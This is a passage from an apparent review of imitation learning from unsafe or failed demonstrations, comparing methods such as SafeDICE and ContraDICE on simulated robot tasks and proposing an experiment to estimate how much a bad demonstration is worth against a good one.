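| Task | Flagged runs | Cost, cloning | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost of the safe runs | Violations, cloning | Violations, SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
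| Balancing a pole | 80 | 184 | 155 | 72 | 48% | 34% |
| Two-legged walking | 10 | 152 | 69 | 56 | 22% | 0% |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 178 | 148 | 97 | 38% | 24% |
| Driving to a goal | 50 | 51 | 39 | 14 | 38% | 21% |
| Pressing buttons | 50 | 98 | 71 | 12 | 49% | 30% |

Two-legged walking had the fewest flagged runs but benefited most. SafeDICE closed 87 percent of the gap between cloning and the safe runs on that task, compared with 26 to 37 percent on the others. The number of flagged runs therefore mattered less than what the unsafe behaviour looked like. The table compares different methods as well as different data, so either could explain the gain. But when Jang and colleagues ran SafeDICE on two-legged walking without the flagged runs, it did worse.

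On the same task, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number of flagged runs was reduced from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. The method that prefers unlabeled runs to flagged ones did about as well as SafeDICE when there were many flagged runs, but its results depended heavily on having that many. Discriminator-weighted cloning did poorly throughout, and the number of flagged runs had little effect on its results.

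Burnwal and colleagues made the same reductions for OSIL on the circling task. The policies became less safe with each cut, although OSIL stayed ahead of its baselines at every size. They attribute the decline to a handful of runs not covering all the ways to go wrong. Keeping all 50 flagged runs but cutting the unlabeled ones from 673 to 100 also made the policies less safe, because flagged runs are less useful when there are few others to compare them with.

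The gain from bad runs also depends on the number of good runs. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* reports the largest gain from failures when successes are scarce. Consistent with this, three to five good runs were enough for near-expert scores in the ContraDICE experiments without any bad ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer ILID, which uses no bad runs, when expert runs are plentiful.

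### Ten well-chosen failures

Adding failures can also make no difference or do slight harm. Miyamoto and colleagues trained their simulated cube-lifting arm on the 50 successes, with and without the failures. Their method gives each demonstration a small learned code that shifts the network's attention, and training pushes the attention patterns of successes and failures apart. When the robot acts, it uses the code of the success whose first camera image looks most like the current one. The table gives success rates for this method and for ordinary cloning, averaged over five training runs with 100 trials each.

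| Training data | Ordinary cloning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| With all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| With 10 failures picked at random | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| With the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| With 10 failures from the middle of the ranking | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| With the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Ordinary cloning copied the failures as if they were good, yet its success rate hardly changed, presumably because most of what happens in a failed lift is fine. With the paper's method, using the ten failures most like successes worked at least as well as using all fifty, while using the ten least like successes worked worse than using none. The differences of two or three points could be chance, but the gap between 79.4 and 71.8 percent is about three standard errors. This result is some of the better evidence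 for Winston's idea that learners gain the most from near misses.

Choosing the ten doesn't save any recording, though, because the model that ranks them is trained on all 100 runs, including all fifty failures. The experiment also doesn't test adding extra successes, which the same operators could perhaps have recorded in the same time.

### Bad runs against good ones

Hoang and colleagues estimate that one good run is as useful as two to five bad ones. On the walking, running and hand tasks, one good run and ten bad ones were enough for ContraDICE to reach its best performance. Without bad runs, it needed three to five good ones, so the ten bad runs replaced two to four good ones.

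The estimate is rough because both curves level off near the expert's score, so they would meet there even if a bad run were worth far more than estimated. If three bad runs had been enough, the rate would be between 0.75 and 1.5. The estimate also covers only the runs after the first good one, since every version of the test had at least one good run.

The fairest comparison so far may be Kalinowska and colleagues' table-wiping task, where replacing two of five good demonstrations with bad ones eliminated collisions. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, but the effort needed to produce good and bad ones can still differ. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson note that failing on purpose may be easier than succeeding for some tasks.

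The time it takes to flag unsafe runs in an existing log depends on how they are found. Suppose one delivery run in 50 ends in a skid and a reviewer needs a minute to check each run. Finding ten skids means checking about 500 runs, which takes more than eight hours and also confirms 490 runs as safe. Few people would prefer 500 safe labels to 490 safe and ten unsafe ones that took the same time. If a sensor or a complaint points out the skids, the reviewer can flag ten of them in ten minutes, the time it would take to label ten safe runs.

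### Other explanations for the gains

Most experiments that add failed demonstrations also enlarge the training set, and the extra data could help for reasons unrelated to failure. Adding an equal number of successful demonstrations instead would provide a fairer comparison, but the result can't be assumed, because more data doesn't always help. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks. For many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of training episodes, and it sometimes fell.

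A more serious problem is that all the unsafe runs for each task came from one policy. Jang and colleagues trained that policy to ignore the cost and a second one to respect it. A classifier can then learn to recognise the first policy's gait, which shows at every step, without learning which steps break the rule. This would explain how ten runs could be enough for two-legged walking. SafeDICE did avoid both kinds of unsafe behaviour in Jang and colleagues' grid-world test, but a grid world has no gait for a classifier to learn instead. The OSIL data are a harder test because they include runs at every level of cost, and the extra flagged runs did help there.

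Simulated demonstrators also fail in more regular ways than people do. Experiments with real people had mixed results. People's failures helped the ping pong robot learn faster in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, but avoiding them sometimes slowed the search in Grollman and Billard's mini-golf experiment.

### An experiment to measure the exchange rate

A direct test would use one task, one log and one learning method, and vary the number of safe and unsafe labels separately. For the delivery robot, the log could hold 1,000 runs by a dozen operators. Researchers would confirm 0, 3, 10 or 30 of these runs as safe and flag 0, 3, 10 or 30 as unsafe, which gives 16 combinations. They would label only runs already in the log, so every combination would use the same recordings. The method could be Abdolmaleki and colleagues' objective, which accepts good examples, bad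 examples or both. The researchers would choose its settings on a different task and keep them fixed.

Each combination must be trained several times, on different samples of the labeled runs, and tested on many trips. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between skid rates of 5 percent and 3 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs about 1,500 trips per combination. That is too many to run on a real wet floor. Operators could instead drive a simulated robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations still contain human mistakes, and researchers could repeat a few of the combinations on a real robot.

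The table shows invented skid rates for some of the combinations.

| Runs confirmed as safe | No flagged runs | 10 flagged runs | 30 flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| 30 | 5% | 4% | 4% |

With three safe runs to start, adding ten flagged runs lowers the skid rate to 8 percent, as does adding seven safe ones, so each added safe run has the same effect as about 1.4 flagged ones. With ten safe runs to start, adding ten flagged runs lowers the rate as much as adding twenty safe ones, so each added safe run has only half the effect of a flagged one. A single ratio would not show this difference. The researchers should also record deliveries and the minutes spent on each label.

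Three further conditions would be worth testing. One group of policies would get ten runs flagged at random, to measure what the labels contribute. Another would get only skids by a single operator. A third would use failures to decide which good runs to record next. *DISEIL* (2026) does this by grouping a policy's failures by type and spreading a budget of 20 new demonstrations across the groups, retraining the policy after each one. If the third condition worked best per hour of labour, failures would be most useful for showing operators where to demonstrate.

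The experiment could also resolve a conflict between the theory and the results so far. By the calculation in bits, an unsafe run provides more information once safe runs have shown that most of its states are safe, so flagged runs should become more useful as safe ones accumulate. In practice, flagged runs have helped most when there were few good runs. Both could be true, because a policy that copies many safe runs stays out of danger without any information about where the danger is. To test this, half the test trips should start at the side door, where no safe run began and the robot has nothing to copy. If the theory is right, flagged runs should keep helping on those trips after they have stopped helping on the others.
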